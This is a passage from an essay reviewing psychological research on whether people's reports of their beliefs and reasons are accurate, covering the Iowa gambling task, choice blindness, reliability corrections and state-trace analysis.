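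Withholding answers helps only if people can tell which of their answers are likely to be right. If the witness dropped three answers at random, on average 4.3 of the remaining seven would be correct, so her quantity would fall to 43% and her accuracy would stay at 62%. Koriat and Goldsmith's account therefore has two parts, monitoring (judging how likely each answer is to be right) and control (deciding how likely it must be before reporting it). *No Special K!* (2007) applied signal detection theory to the decision to report or withhold an answer, using questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam. In this kind of analysis, H is the share of a person's correct answers that she volunteers, and F is the same share for her wrong answers. In the second row of the table, H is 90% and F is 37%.

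People can also protect their accuracy by being vague. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) call the level of detail in an answer its "grain size" and argue that people choose it strategically. A witness who doesn't know exactly when a car passed can say "in the afternoon" instead of "at ten past three", which would probably be wrong. She can usually do this when the question is open, but not when she has to choose from a list of exact times. Someone who seems to know less when she answers in her own words may therefore have chosen a level of detail she was confident in.

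### Four decks of cards

A dispute about a card game, the Iowa gambling task, has raised the same problem for knowledge that people build up gradually, rather than knowledge of single objects and facts. A player repeatedly takes a card from one of four decks. Each card pays $100 in play money in two of the decks and $50 in the other two. Some cards also carry a loss, and these losses are so large in the $100 decks that on average the player loses $25 per card there and gains $25 per card in the $50 decks. She doesn't know any of this at the start, and the game ends after 100 cards.

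In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked players to tell them everything they knew about what was going on and how they felt about the game. Judging by their answers, players began to have a hunch about the decks at around the 50th card and could explain the difference at around the 80th. But the researchers reported that players already preferred the better decks before they had a hunch. Players also began to sweat slightly more before taking a card from a bad deck. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious emotional signals steer people towards good choices before they know why the choices are good. This is part of Antonio Damasio's "somatic marker" hypothesis, in which bodily feelings help people make decisions.

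Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions were too broad. A player might not think of everything she knew, or might keep quiet about an idea that she was still testing. They randomly assigned 40 students to two groups. Half answered the original questions, and half answered a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck, to say what they expected to win or lose from it on average, and to name the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one. It also asked how much each deck paid, how often it produced a loss and how large the losses were. From these last answers the researchers could calculate what the player ought to expect:

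expected result per card = payment − (share of cards with a loss × average loss)

One of the $100 decks has a single loss of $1,250 in every ten cards. A player who knew this would expect to lose an average of $25 per card ($100 − 0.1 × $1,250). If she thought the loss came only once in twenty cards, she would expect to gain $37.50 per card and should keep choosing that deck.

When asked the original questions, players again seemed to choose well before they fully understood the game. When given the questionnaire, most players showed on every measure that they knew which decks had been best for them so far, starting with the first set of questions, after 20 cards. They showed this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give estimates of payments and losses that justified the choice. One woman's estimates didn't fit her good choices on three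 occasions, but she had described in words what was wrong with the other decks.

Students in both groups played the same game, so this is a direct comparison between open and specific questions. The questionnaire might have taught players something, since they tended to choose especially well on the card immediately after it. But the effect seemed to last only one card, and the two groups did about equally well overall.

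Maia and McClelland also defined a good choice differently. The card order is fixed, and the $100 decks are ahead early in the game; the deck with the $1,250 loss first gives nine wins in a row. A player who prefers these decks at that stage is following her experience. Because the definitions differ, it is unsafe to compare the sweating in the original study with knowledge in the new one. Maia and McClelland (2005) therefore checked when players knew that the $50 decks were better, and found that at least 80% knew by the 50th card on every measure. They point out that the original study found no statistically significant extra sweating before that point. They had already noted that the preference for good decks before a hunch was not significant. When other researchers later combined specific questions with skin recordings, they found no useful warning signal before players knew enough to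 guide their choices.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, accepted that asking people what they know is a poor way to find unconscious knowledge, but said their theory didn't depend on players being ignorant. Some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, and didn't sweat before doing so. On this view, emotional signals lead people to act on what they know.

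These patients' behaviour did differ from their knowledge, but in the opposite direction from the original claim, since they could report more than they used. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients have trouble abandoning a habit. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the decks so that the $100 cards no longer looked good at the start, similar patients played about as well as healthy people. This supports the habit explanation, because a missing emotional signal should have harmed their play in both versions.

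The questionnaire also can't show whether a player who gives a good reason for her choice actually used that reason. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that conscious and unconscious learning could happen side by side, and that people might work out their estimates only when asked. They suggest giving players a second task that occupies their working memory. If their choices stayed good while their reports got worse, unconscious learning would look much more likely.

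### What a test of awareness needs

In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John set out two requirements for anyone who wants to show that people have learned something unconsciously. The information requirement is that the test of awareness must ask about the knowledge that actually produces the behaviour. The sensitivity requirement is that the test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. ("Sensitivity" here describes the test, whereas d' describes the person.)

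Experiments with made-up grammars show why the information requirement matters. People memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then sort new strings by whether they follow the rules. They do better than chance but can't state the rules. They may be accepting strings with familiar pairs of letters rather than using unconscious knowledge of the rules. If so, their ignorance of the rules is irrelevant, and a researcher should ask which pairs they remember.

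The original questions in the Iowa gambling task failed the sensitivity requirement, and so does the question about noticing anything unusual. Open questions are especially likely to fail it, so researchers who rely on them will tend to overestimate unconscious knowledge. Forced choices can lead to the opposite error. If unconscious knowledge can influence a guess, a correct guess doesn't prove awareness, and researchers who count every correct choice as conscious will tend to underestimate unconscious knowledge.

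In a 2014 review of research on decision-making, Ben Newell and Shanks applied a longer list of requirements. They asked whether tests of awareness were reliable, relevant to the decision, sensitive, and given during the behaviour or immediately after it. They concluded that there was little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions, including in the Iowa gambling task. The requirements are demanding, though, and a study that fails them leaves open whether its participants were aware.

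The best remaining case for unconscious knowledge is probably the relative blindsight that Michel and Lau describe. It doesn't require a patient to be completely unaware, which would be almost impossible to prove. A researcher could make objects in the healthy part of her visual field faint enough that she discriminates them only as well as those in the damaged part, then compare what she says she sees in each. If she reports seeing much less in the damaged part, poor discrimination can't explain the difference.

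A higher criterion for saying "yes" could still explain the results. Techniques like state-trace analysis test whether a single underlying quantity could produce both sets of results, but the researcher could also try to change the criterion directly, for instance by paying the patient for each correct "yes". If the patient had been holding back faint experiences, she should start to report them. If she begins to say "yes" at the right times but insists that she is only guessing and still sees nothing, caution is a much weaker explanation, although she might be having an experience so unlike normal sight that she doesn't recognise it as seeing.

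## Can people report why they hold a belief?

A parent who says she prefers the smaller of two schools is reporting what she thinks. If she adds that she prefers it because the teachers seem kinder, she is also making a claim about what caused her preference. She could be wrong about the cause even if she is right about the preference. Perhaps she visited that school second and would have preferred the other one if she had reversed the order.

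Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They suggested that someone explaining her own preference works out what would plausibly make a person prefer such a thing, much as a stranger would. But they accepted that people have private knowledge of many other things, including their focus of attention, feelings, plans and evaluations. Their argument therefore casts much more doubt on people's explanations of why they hold a belief than on their reports of what they believe.

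### Stockings, detergents and a power saw

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various things. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

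People also reported influences that apparently made no difference. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. More than half of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but on average they rated the film no lower than students who watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This would normally make the results unrepresentative, but their predictions about what would influence people were often wrong. Most of the things they expected to have an effect had none, and many of the things they expected to have no effect did have one.

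### Explaining like a stranger

If people can observe their own mental processes, they should explain their judgements better than someone who is only guessing. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a long job application, varying five details about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect ratings like these.

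The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Rating | Participants' explanations and observers' guesses | Participants' explanations and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants explained their ratings of intelligence very accurately, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Most people know that a strong academic record makes a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct explanation is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Researchers can apply the same standard to language models.

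Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, replied that nothing could prove Nisbett and Wilson wrong, because they could count a bad explanation as support for their theory and dismiss a good one as a good guess. This objection seems too strong, because participants could have been more accurate than the observers, which would have counted against the theory. Smith and Miller's statistical objection is more damaging. They reanalysed the job application data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

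The original numbers are weak evidence because each correlation in the table compares only five details. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The three low figures in the last column are therefore compatible with either considerable insight or none.

Smith and Miller also argue that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in such a way that participants lack the information needed to identify them. A researcher discovers the effect of "ocean–moon" by comparing two groups, while each student experiences only one condition. The comparison also can't show which individuals were wrong. Of every 100 students who learned a word pair, about 20 gave the expected answer, but about 10 of them would have given it anyway. A student who says she thought of Tide because her mother uses it may be one of those 10, in which case her explanation could be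 correct.

The stockings seem a clearer case, because they were identical in quality. But *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment tested whether people knew what caused their decision, whereas introspection is about the decision process itself. Suppose a shopper compared the pairs and chose the last one because it felt softest. Its position may have made it feel softer. If so, she would be right that she chose it for its softness, but wrong about why it felt softest.

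### Testing one person at a time

Researchers need many choices from a person to find out whether that person's explanation is right. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices each, either between homes to rent or between films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. Someone who nearly always took the larger home, however bad its kitchen, must have cared a lot about size. The researchers compared these estimates with the weights each person reported.

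The correlation between the two sets of weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without these people, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues described the task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

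Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison in a way that made it harder for participants to outperform observers. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned more for describing them accurately. Observers still did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. People therefore knew something about their choices that the choices alone did not reveal. They might have relied on what they already knew about themselves, such as a hatred of small homes, rather than on introspection. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging.

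These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they chose, showed them every relevant feature and later asked about those same features. They did not test whether people would notice an influence that wasn't in the table. Someone may know how much the kitchen mattered to her without realising that she favours whichever home she sees last.

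### Thinking aloud

In the 1980s, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon explained why some reports about thinking should be better than others. On their account, people can report information that is currently in their attention because they only have to put it into words. They can't report steps that never reached their attention, so if asked to explain them, they have to infer an answer.

Their preferred method is thinking aloud, in which people say whatever passes through their minds during a task, without trying to describe or explain it to anyone. Someone multiplying 24 by 7 might say, "Seven fours, twenty-eight, carry two, fourteen, sixteen, one hundred and sixty-eight." This shows that she started with the units, but not how she got from "seven fours" to "twenty-eight", because the answer simply came to her. If a researcher asks why she started with the units, she may say that she learned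 to do it that way at school. This is probably true, but she wasn't thinking about school while she multiplied.

Speaking during a task could change how people do it. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while they worked with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud made people slower but had almost no average effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than those who worked silently. Teachers make use of this, because students who explain new material to themselves tend to learn more of it.

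An average effect near zero could result from benefits on some tasks and harm on others. Even if thinking aloud does not change performance, people may still leave out some of their thoughts. But the difference between thinking aloud and explaining matters for studying how people reach opinions, because asking them for reasons along the way may lead them to a better-argued opinion than they would otherwise have had.

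### Defending a choice they didn't make

Researchers can rarely prove that a person's explanation of their choice is false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*. They showed participants two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly switched the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

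People noticed only about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made, and sometimes praised a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson's team called this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) connects it to Nisbett and Wilson's article, which was widely cited but had not led to a continuing programme of experiments.

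When the team switched samples of jam and tea, people detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. This suggests that people don't miss the switch just because two unfamiliar faces are easy to confuse.

The team also found that people explained switched choices and real ones in very similar ways. A fluent and confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone knows why she made a choice. Some explanations may still be accurate. Someone who says "I liked her smile" after both kinds of trial could be right about the real choice and wrong about the switched one.

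Better questioning seems to help. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. With this help, they detected about 80% of the switches. The help may have improved their memory of which face they chose without improving their knowledge of why they chose it. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers train people to attend to their thinking and then check whether the weights they report match their choices more closely.

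### Switching political opinions

Choice blindness also affects opinions that people might be expected to know well. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, ran an experiment just before Sweden's 2010 election, when a left-wing and a right-wing coalition were competing for power:

1. People said how they intended to vote and rated their agreement with 12 statements on which the two coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased".
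2. The experimenter secretly filled in another answer sheet that favoured the opposite side, and stuck it over the original.
3. People explained some of the altered answers, and could correct any that looked wrong.
4. The experimenter added up the answers to show which coalition they favoured, then asked again about voting.

People corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and just over half of the people corrected at least one. When they made a correction, they usually said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The altered answers placed 92% of people on the opposite side from their original one, and all of them accepted the result. By then they had little reason to object, since the total followed from answers they had already accepted.

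Hall and colleagues report that 48% of people were willing to consider changing sides, compared with about 10% whom polls identified as undecided. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the switch, because about 18% of participants were undecided from the start. About 29% began with a preference and then changed sides or became undecided. That is still a large change, and people who explained their real answers hardly changed their positions.

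Studies in other countries have had mixed results. In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions. It also found that people were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they didn't notice the alteration, which suggests that some trace of the original opinion remained. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found that false feedback could make both Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to the competing candidates, at least briefly.

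The change in attitude can also last for at least a week. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a tablet that moved some answers across the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing. They randomly assigned 140 people either to confirm their answers or to confirm and explain them. People corrected only half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, but the group that had explained their answers had shifted considerably more. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

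Giving reasons for an opinion can strengthen it, even when the opinion came from a trick. Some of the difference may come from the extra time people spent thinking about an answer when they had to explain it. But an interviewer who asks "Why do you think so?" after every question should expect the asking to affect some of the answers she gets next time.

### When a question changes a feeling

Feelings are also subject to reactivity. In 2012 Katharina Kircanski, Matthew Lieberman and Michelle Craske had people who feared spiders approach a live one, and some put their fear into words as they approached. A week later, these people sweated less near a spider than people who had used other techniques or none. They did not report feeling less afraid, so a researcher who relied on their reports alone would have missed the change.

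Rating a feeling can have an effect too. Karim Kassam and Wendy Berry Mendes found in 2013 that having to rate their emotions changed how people's hearts and blood vessels reacted to a situation designed to make them angry, but not to one designed to make them ashamed. It's hard to predict which feelings a question will change, so researchers can ask it of a random half of their participants and compare the two halves on something other than self-report, such as heart rate or later behaviour.

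### Which reports to trust

People are usually most reliable about what they were attending to a moment ago, but even then they can miss part of what happened. In *Limits on Introspection*, people estimated how long they had taken to complete a simple task, and their estimates closely followed the real times. But when a second task delayed them, their estimates left out the delay.

People can be much less reliable about what they used to believe. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, who got students to write essays against their own opinions. Many students changed their opinions as a result, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinions. Students in a control group remembered correctly. A researcher who wants to know whether people have changed their minds should therefore ask for their opinions at both times,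 rather than ask them to remember the earlier ones.

People report their reasons more reliably when they used those reasons deliberately. In experiments where people learn to sort things into categories, those who consciously test one rule after another can describe what they did, while those who learn through repeated exposure, without looking for a rule, describe it inaccurately. Nisbett and Wilson also found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists have some idea of how they weigh evidence, and attributed this to the rules these professionals learn in training. An accurate report is equally useful for predicting what a stockbroker will do whether it comes from introspection or from a textbook.

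Most of these experiments are about choices and ratings that people had just made. It's harder to explain a belief held for many years. Someone who believes that smoking causes cancer can probably cite good evidence, but she may have believed it since childhood because her mother told her. If a researcher asks why she believes it, she could reasonably give either reason. "How did you first come to think so?" and "What would you say to someone who doubted it?" are clearer questions, and people can often answer the second well even when they have forgotten the answer to the first.

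The researcher can also test a stated reason. When the parent says she prefers the smaller school because of its teachers, he could ask her to choose between many pairs of described schools, varying the teachers, the size and the order in which she reads about them. If she usually picks the school with kinder teachers, she is probably right about what matters to her. If she usually picks whichever school she reads about last, she may still sincerely prefer the smaller school, but her visit to it may have mattered more than its teachers did.

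## How can an artefact be told from a real dissociation?

Two reports of the same belief can disagree for at least five reasons. Only one of them, that the reports draw on two separate states, requires the person to be divided. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary in no particular direction, even when the question stays the same | Ask each question twice |
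| Different response criterion | People accept more claims in one format, true and false alike, but tell true from false equally well in both | Include false claims; pay for accuracy |
| Different understanding | The gap shrinks when both questions make their meaning clear | Reword the questions; ask people to paraphrase them |
| Opinion constructed when asked | Answers follow whatever people have just heard or thought about | Vary the preceding questions at random; ask again weeks later |
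| Two states | The gap survives the other checks, and each report predicts different behaviour | Measure several kinds of behaviour |

Sometimes one check explains much of the gap. Clearer wording, for instance, greatly improved children's open answers about the shape of the Earth.

Constructed opinions are the hardest to classify, because people may have stable thoughts about a subject without having a stable opinion. The political scientist John Zaller argued in the early 1990s that most people hold a mixture of considerations on an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a woman has six thoughts in favour of free trade and four against. Each time someone asks, three of the ten come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. On average, she will favour trade in two interviews out of three, and there is a 44% chance that she will give opposite answers in any two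 interviews, even though none of her thoughts has changed.

If Zaller is right, the average of a respondent's answers over many interviews measures something lasting. Norbert Schwarz gives more weight to what the question and its context bring to mind, so on his account the answers will be stable only if the context is.

### Correcting for random error

Random error makes two measures of the same belief look less alike than they are. Suppose people rate their trust in scientists on a scale and, two weeks later, say in their own words what they think of scientists. Coders score these answers for trust, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.35. This might look like evidence of two attitudes. But perhaps the scale correlates at only 0.5 with itself when people answer it again, and the open question at only 0.6. The standard correction is:

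corrected correlation = r / √(rxx × ryy)

Here r is the observed correlation, and rxx and ryy are the reliabilities of the two measures. The result is 0.35 / √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.64.

If the corrected figure were close to 1, both questions would put people in almost the same order, and there would be little for a second state to explain. A figure of 0.64 is consistent with a second state, but also with lasting differences in how people understand the questions. It is also imprecise. With 100 people, the margin of error around 0.35 runs from about 0.17 to 0.51, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.93, even if we knew the reliabilities exactly.

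The corrected correlation also depends on which measure of reliability is used. Two coders may agree at 0.9 about how much trust an answer expresses, but their agreement doesn't measure how much the things people mention change from one day to the next. A researcher who used 0.9 instead of 0.6 as the reliability of the open question would get a corrected correlation of only 0.52, and might mistake this day-to-day variation for a real dissociation.

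The correction also requires the same people to answer both questions. In most of the experiments on lists of options, each person saw only one version, so the correction can't be applied.

### Several beliefs and several methods

Correcting for random error doesn't remove the effects of habits in how people answer. Someone who agrees with almost any statement will do so every time, which makes her answers more reliable without making them more valid. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed detecting such habits by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

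One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which measured several traits through ratings by other pupils and through a word-association test. The figures for courtesy and honesty were as follows, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Courtesy (pupils) | Honesty (pupils) | Courtesy (word test) | Honesty (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Courtesy (pupils)** | (0.82) | | | |
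| **Honesty (pupils)** | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| **Courtesy (word test)** | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| **Honesty (word test)** | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

If the pupils' ratings and the word test both measured courtesy, their courtesy scores should correlate clearly. That correlation should be stronger than the one between courtesy in the ratings and honesty on the word test. Ideally, it should also be stronger than the correlation between two different traits measured by the same method. The traits should also be related to each other in the same way in both methods.

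The study did very badly, because the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, while the pupils' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. Correcting for unreliability raises the first figure to only 0.27 and the second to 0.91. The pupils apparently had a general opinion of each classmate and hardly distinguished courtesy from honesty.

Researchers can make the same comparison for beliefs. Suppose ratings of trust in scientists correlate more with ratings of trust in plumbers than with what people write about scientists. Then the rating format probably affects the ratings more than people's views of scientists do. But trusting people may just trust everyone, so Campbell and Fiske advise including traits that we expect to be unrelated.

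Disagreement between two methods suggests three possibilities: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is "not a functional unity". The last is a dissociation, and correlations alone often can't distinguish it from the others. What counts as a trait also depends on the researcher's purpose, since a tendency to agree is a nuisance in an opinion poll but the trait of interest in a study of acquiescence. Later statistical models try to separate traits from methods, but Marsh and colleagues point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that these models often fail to produce a solution and that researchers disagree about which version to use.

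### When one answer changes and the other doesn't

Experimenters often look for a change that affects one measure but not another. This pattern, called a single dissociation, is weak evidence for two states because some measures are more sensitive than others.

Imagine that a health department sends people leaflets saying that loneliness harms the heart. Each leaflet strengthens the idea by the same amount. People choose loneliness from a list of causes of heart disease if the idea is moderately strong, but volunteer it only if the idea is very strong:

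| Leaflets | Choose it from a list | Volunteer it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0.1% |
| One | 69% | 2% |
| Two | 93% | 16% |
| Three | 99% | 50% |

(The percentages assume that strength follows a bell curve, that each leaflet raises the average by one standard deviation, and that the thresholds are 0.5 and 3 standard deviations above the starting average.)

The first leaflet adds 38 points to the share who choose loneliness but only 2 to the share who volunteer it, a change that a small survey would miss. The third leaflet adds 34 points to the share who volunteer it but only 6 to the share who choose it, because almost everyone already chose it. Only one quantity changed, but a researcher might conclude from these results that people recognise causes using one kind of belief and recall them using another.

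Many psychologists would count this pair of results as a double dissociation, in which one change affects only the first measure and another affects only the second. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, use a stricter definition, in which one measure rises and the other falls between the same two conditions. A single quantity can't produce this pattern if increasing it never lowers either measure. The different definitions probably explain why Dunn and Kalish (2018), in *Functional Dissociation*, could report a double dissociation that a single quantity would account for, while Ashby and Bamber prove that this is impossible.

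State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, looks for this kind of reversal. The researcher plots one measure against the other, with a point for each condition. If both measures rise with a single quantity, the points will lie on a curve that never turns down, apart from sampling error. The points for the four leaflet groups lie on such a curve. Suppose a fifth group got no leaflet but heard about loneliness on the radio that morning, and 45% of them choose it and 25% volunteer it. Fewer of them choose it than in the group that got two leaflets, but more volunteer it. No rising curve fits both groups' points, so at least two quantities must have changed.

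One of these two quantities could be how plausible people find the idea, and the other how easily it comes to mind, so they need not be two beliefs. In signal detection theory, sensitivity and the response criterion are likewise separate quantities in one decision.

A single curve doesn't prove that only one quantity changed, either. Two quantities may have changed together, or the researcher may have chosen measures that combine them in the same way. For example, if displays with and without an object are equally common, the share of correct answers depends only on the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Plotting the share of correct answers against that difference therefore gives a straight line, however much sensitivity and caution vary.

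Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, recommended replacing reasoning from dissociations with state-trace analysis. The method has since led to a long dispute about how people learn categories. In one experiment, having to remember something else at the same time made people worse at learning categories that followed a simple rule, but hardly worse at learning categories that didn't. This suggested two learning systems. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool for assessing the number of cognitive systems*, report that the results fitted a single curve once they excluded people who had learned nothing. They argue that a single dissociation has "no evidential value", because a tiny fall in the apparently unaffected measure would be consistent with a single underlying quantity, but a tiny rise would not.

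Stephens, Matzke and Hayes went further in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (2019), concluding from many reanalysed studies that most such dissociations disappear under the new test. Ashby and Bamber object that a single curve is compatible with any number of single dissociations, so finding one can't show that the dissociations are absent. They are right, but their objection doesn't restore the dissociations as evidence for two systems. A two-system theory might have predicted them in advance, which would give it some support, but a theory with one quantity might have predicted them too.

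Both sides agree that state-trace analysis can't be used to determine the number of mental systems. Dunn and colleagues say this is because psychologists have no agreed definition of a system. Ashby and Bamber offer a definition and prove that models with one system and models with several can produce the same plots, except when part of the plot is exactly horizontal or vertical. *State-trace analysis: dissociable processes in a connectionist network?* reports simulations in which a single simple neural network produced more than one curve.

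### What each report predicts

A more direct test is to compare how well the two reports predict behaviour. If they measure one belief with different amounts of random error, the more reliable report should predict every kind of behaviour better, and by the same factor. Suppose a scale has a reliability of 0.8 and an open question 0.4, and the belief behind both correlates at 0.5 with donating money and at 0.3 with signing petitions. If we measure the behaviour perfectly, the scale will correlate at 0.45 with donating and 0.27 with signing, and the open question at 0.32 and 0.19. The scale's correlation is about 1.4 times as large in both cases.

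The two reports together would predict donations better than the scale alone even if both measured the same state, because two imperfect measures contain more information than one. This improvement is therefore no evidence of two states. A crossover would be much stronger evidence, for example if the scale predicted donations better than the open question did, but the open question predicted petitions better.

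Even a crossover can arise because each question resembles the behaviour it predicts. Free text may predict what people bring up with friends because both are open-ended, and a forced choice may predict how they vote in a referendum because a ballot paper also lists options. Researchers should therefore include behaviour that resembles neither question, such as where people spend their money or which news they read.

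Another useful test is whether a person draws inferences from the belief she reports. Someone who really thinks loneliness harms the heart should expect widowed people to have more heart attacks, other things being equal, even if she has never considered the question. If she chose loneliness only because the leaflet made the word familiar, she may have no view about widowed people.

Researchers can also challenge a belief by showing some people good evidence against it and asking others the same question with the options in a different order. A belief should respond more to the evidence than to the order. An opinion constructed on the spot may change in both cases. If nothing changes the answer, the person may be confident for good reasons or may be repeating a slogan. Asking her what follows from the belief can help researchers tell which.

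### A professor who affirms equality

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She is convinced that all races are equally intelligent and defends this view sincerely and often. Yet on the first day of class, black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student writes an excellent essay than when another student does, although black students write them just as often. This bias affects her marking.

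A researcher could test a marker's grading by randomly changing the students' names on the essays she marks. If her marks contain only random error, she will mark white students down as often as black ones, and over enough essays the difference will average out.

She might instead require a better essay before she calls a black student's work excellent. This difference in her response criterion should not be dismissed as an artefact. In signal detection theory, a stricter criterion suits someone who expects excellent essays to be rarer, so it may reflect what she expects. It could also suit someone who thinks undeserved praise does these students particular harm.

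Juliet may also take "equally intelligent" to mean equal in potential, while believing that essays partly reflect the schools students attended. She could then expect weaker essays from some groups without contradicting herself. The researcher can check this by asking her to predict her students' average marks. But her belief about schooling can't justify giving different marks to the same essay.

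Juliet probably didn't construct her opinion when asked, since she has argued for equality for years. That explanation is more plausible for someone who ticked "agree" without having thought about it. Her answer might change with the preceding question, and she might struggle to say what follows from it.

A single quantity, how egalitarian Juliet is, could explain both her affirming equality and her unfair marking. Affirming equality is easier than marking fairly late at night, so a moderately egalitarian person might manage the first and fail at the second. To rule out this explanation, a researcher could look for a group of professors who affirm equality less firmly than people like Juliet but mark more fairly. If such a group exists, at least two quantities are involved, although the second might be patience or care in marking. The case for two states that both concern race would be stronger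 if Juliet's marking also predicted whom she would hire and whose intelligence she would notice in conversation, while her stated view predicted which side she would take in an argument.

### What does she believe?

Even if Juliet's arguments and her marking come from different states, philosophers disagree about which state is her belief. On one view, her sincere judgement determines what she believes. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, calls this intellectualism and argues against it. According to Schwitzgebel, Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler defend versions in which belief belongs to the part of our mental life that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls the automatic and habitual responses "alief", so in her terms Juliet believes in equality but has a racist alief.

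Zimmerman supports this view with cases of absent-mindedness. Suppose Ben reads that a bridge is closed but drives towards it the next morning out of habit. It would be odd to call him ignorant or to argue with him about the bridge, because he only needs a reminder. Schwitzgebel replies that Ben could still criticise himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. He also doubts that evidence affects only our considered judgements. People who start using a new car park may immediately walk the right way without thinking, while many people would be slow to give up a political conviction if the evidence turned against it.

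Researchers could test this part of the dispute by giving people like Juliet evidence about their own students and seeing whether their marking or their stated views change more. Schwitzgebel cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues, who reported that a measure of automatic prejudice fell sharply during Barack Obama's presidential campaign. If that result is right, some automatic responses change with experience, but the study doesn't show that people changed how they treated anyone.

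David Hunter's view is nearly the opposite of Gendler's. He thinks to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would serve your goals if it were true. On this view, Juliet could believe that black people are less intelligent while being "alienated" from this belief, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. But hardly anyone says, "I believe this, and it is false". Juliet is also disposed to reject the belief, and this affects what she argues and how she tries to correct herself.

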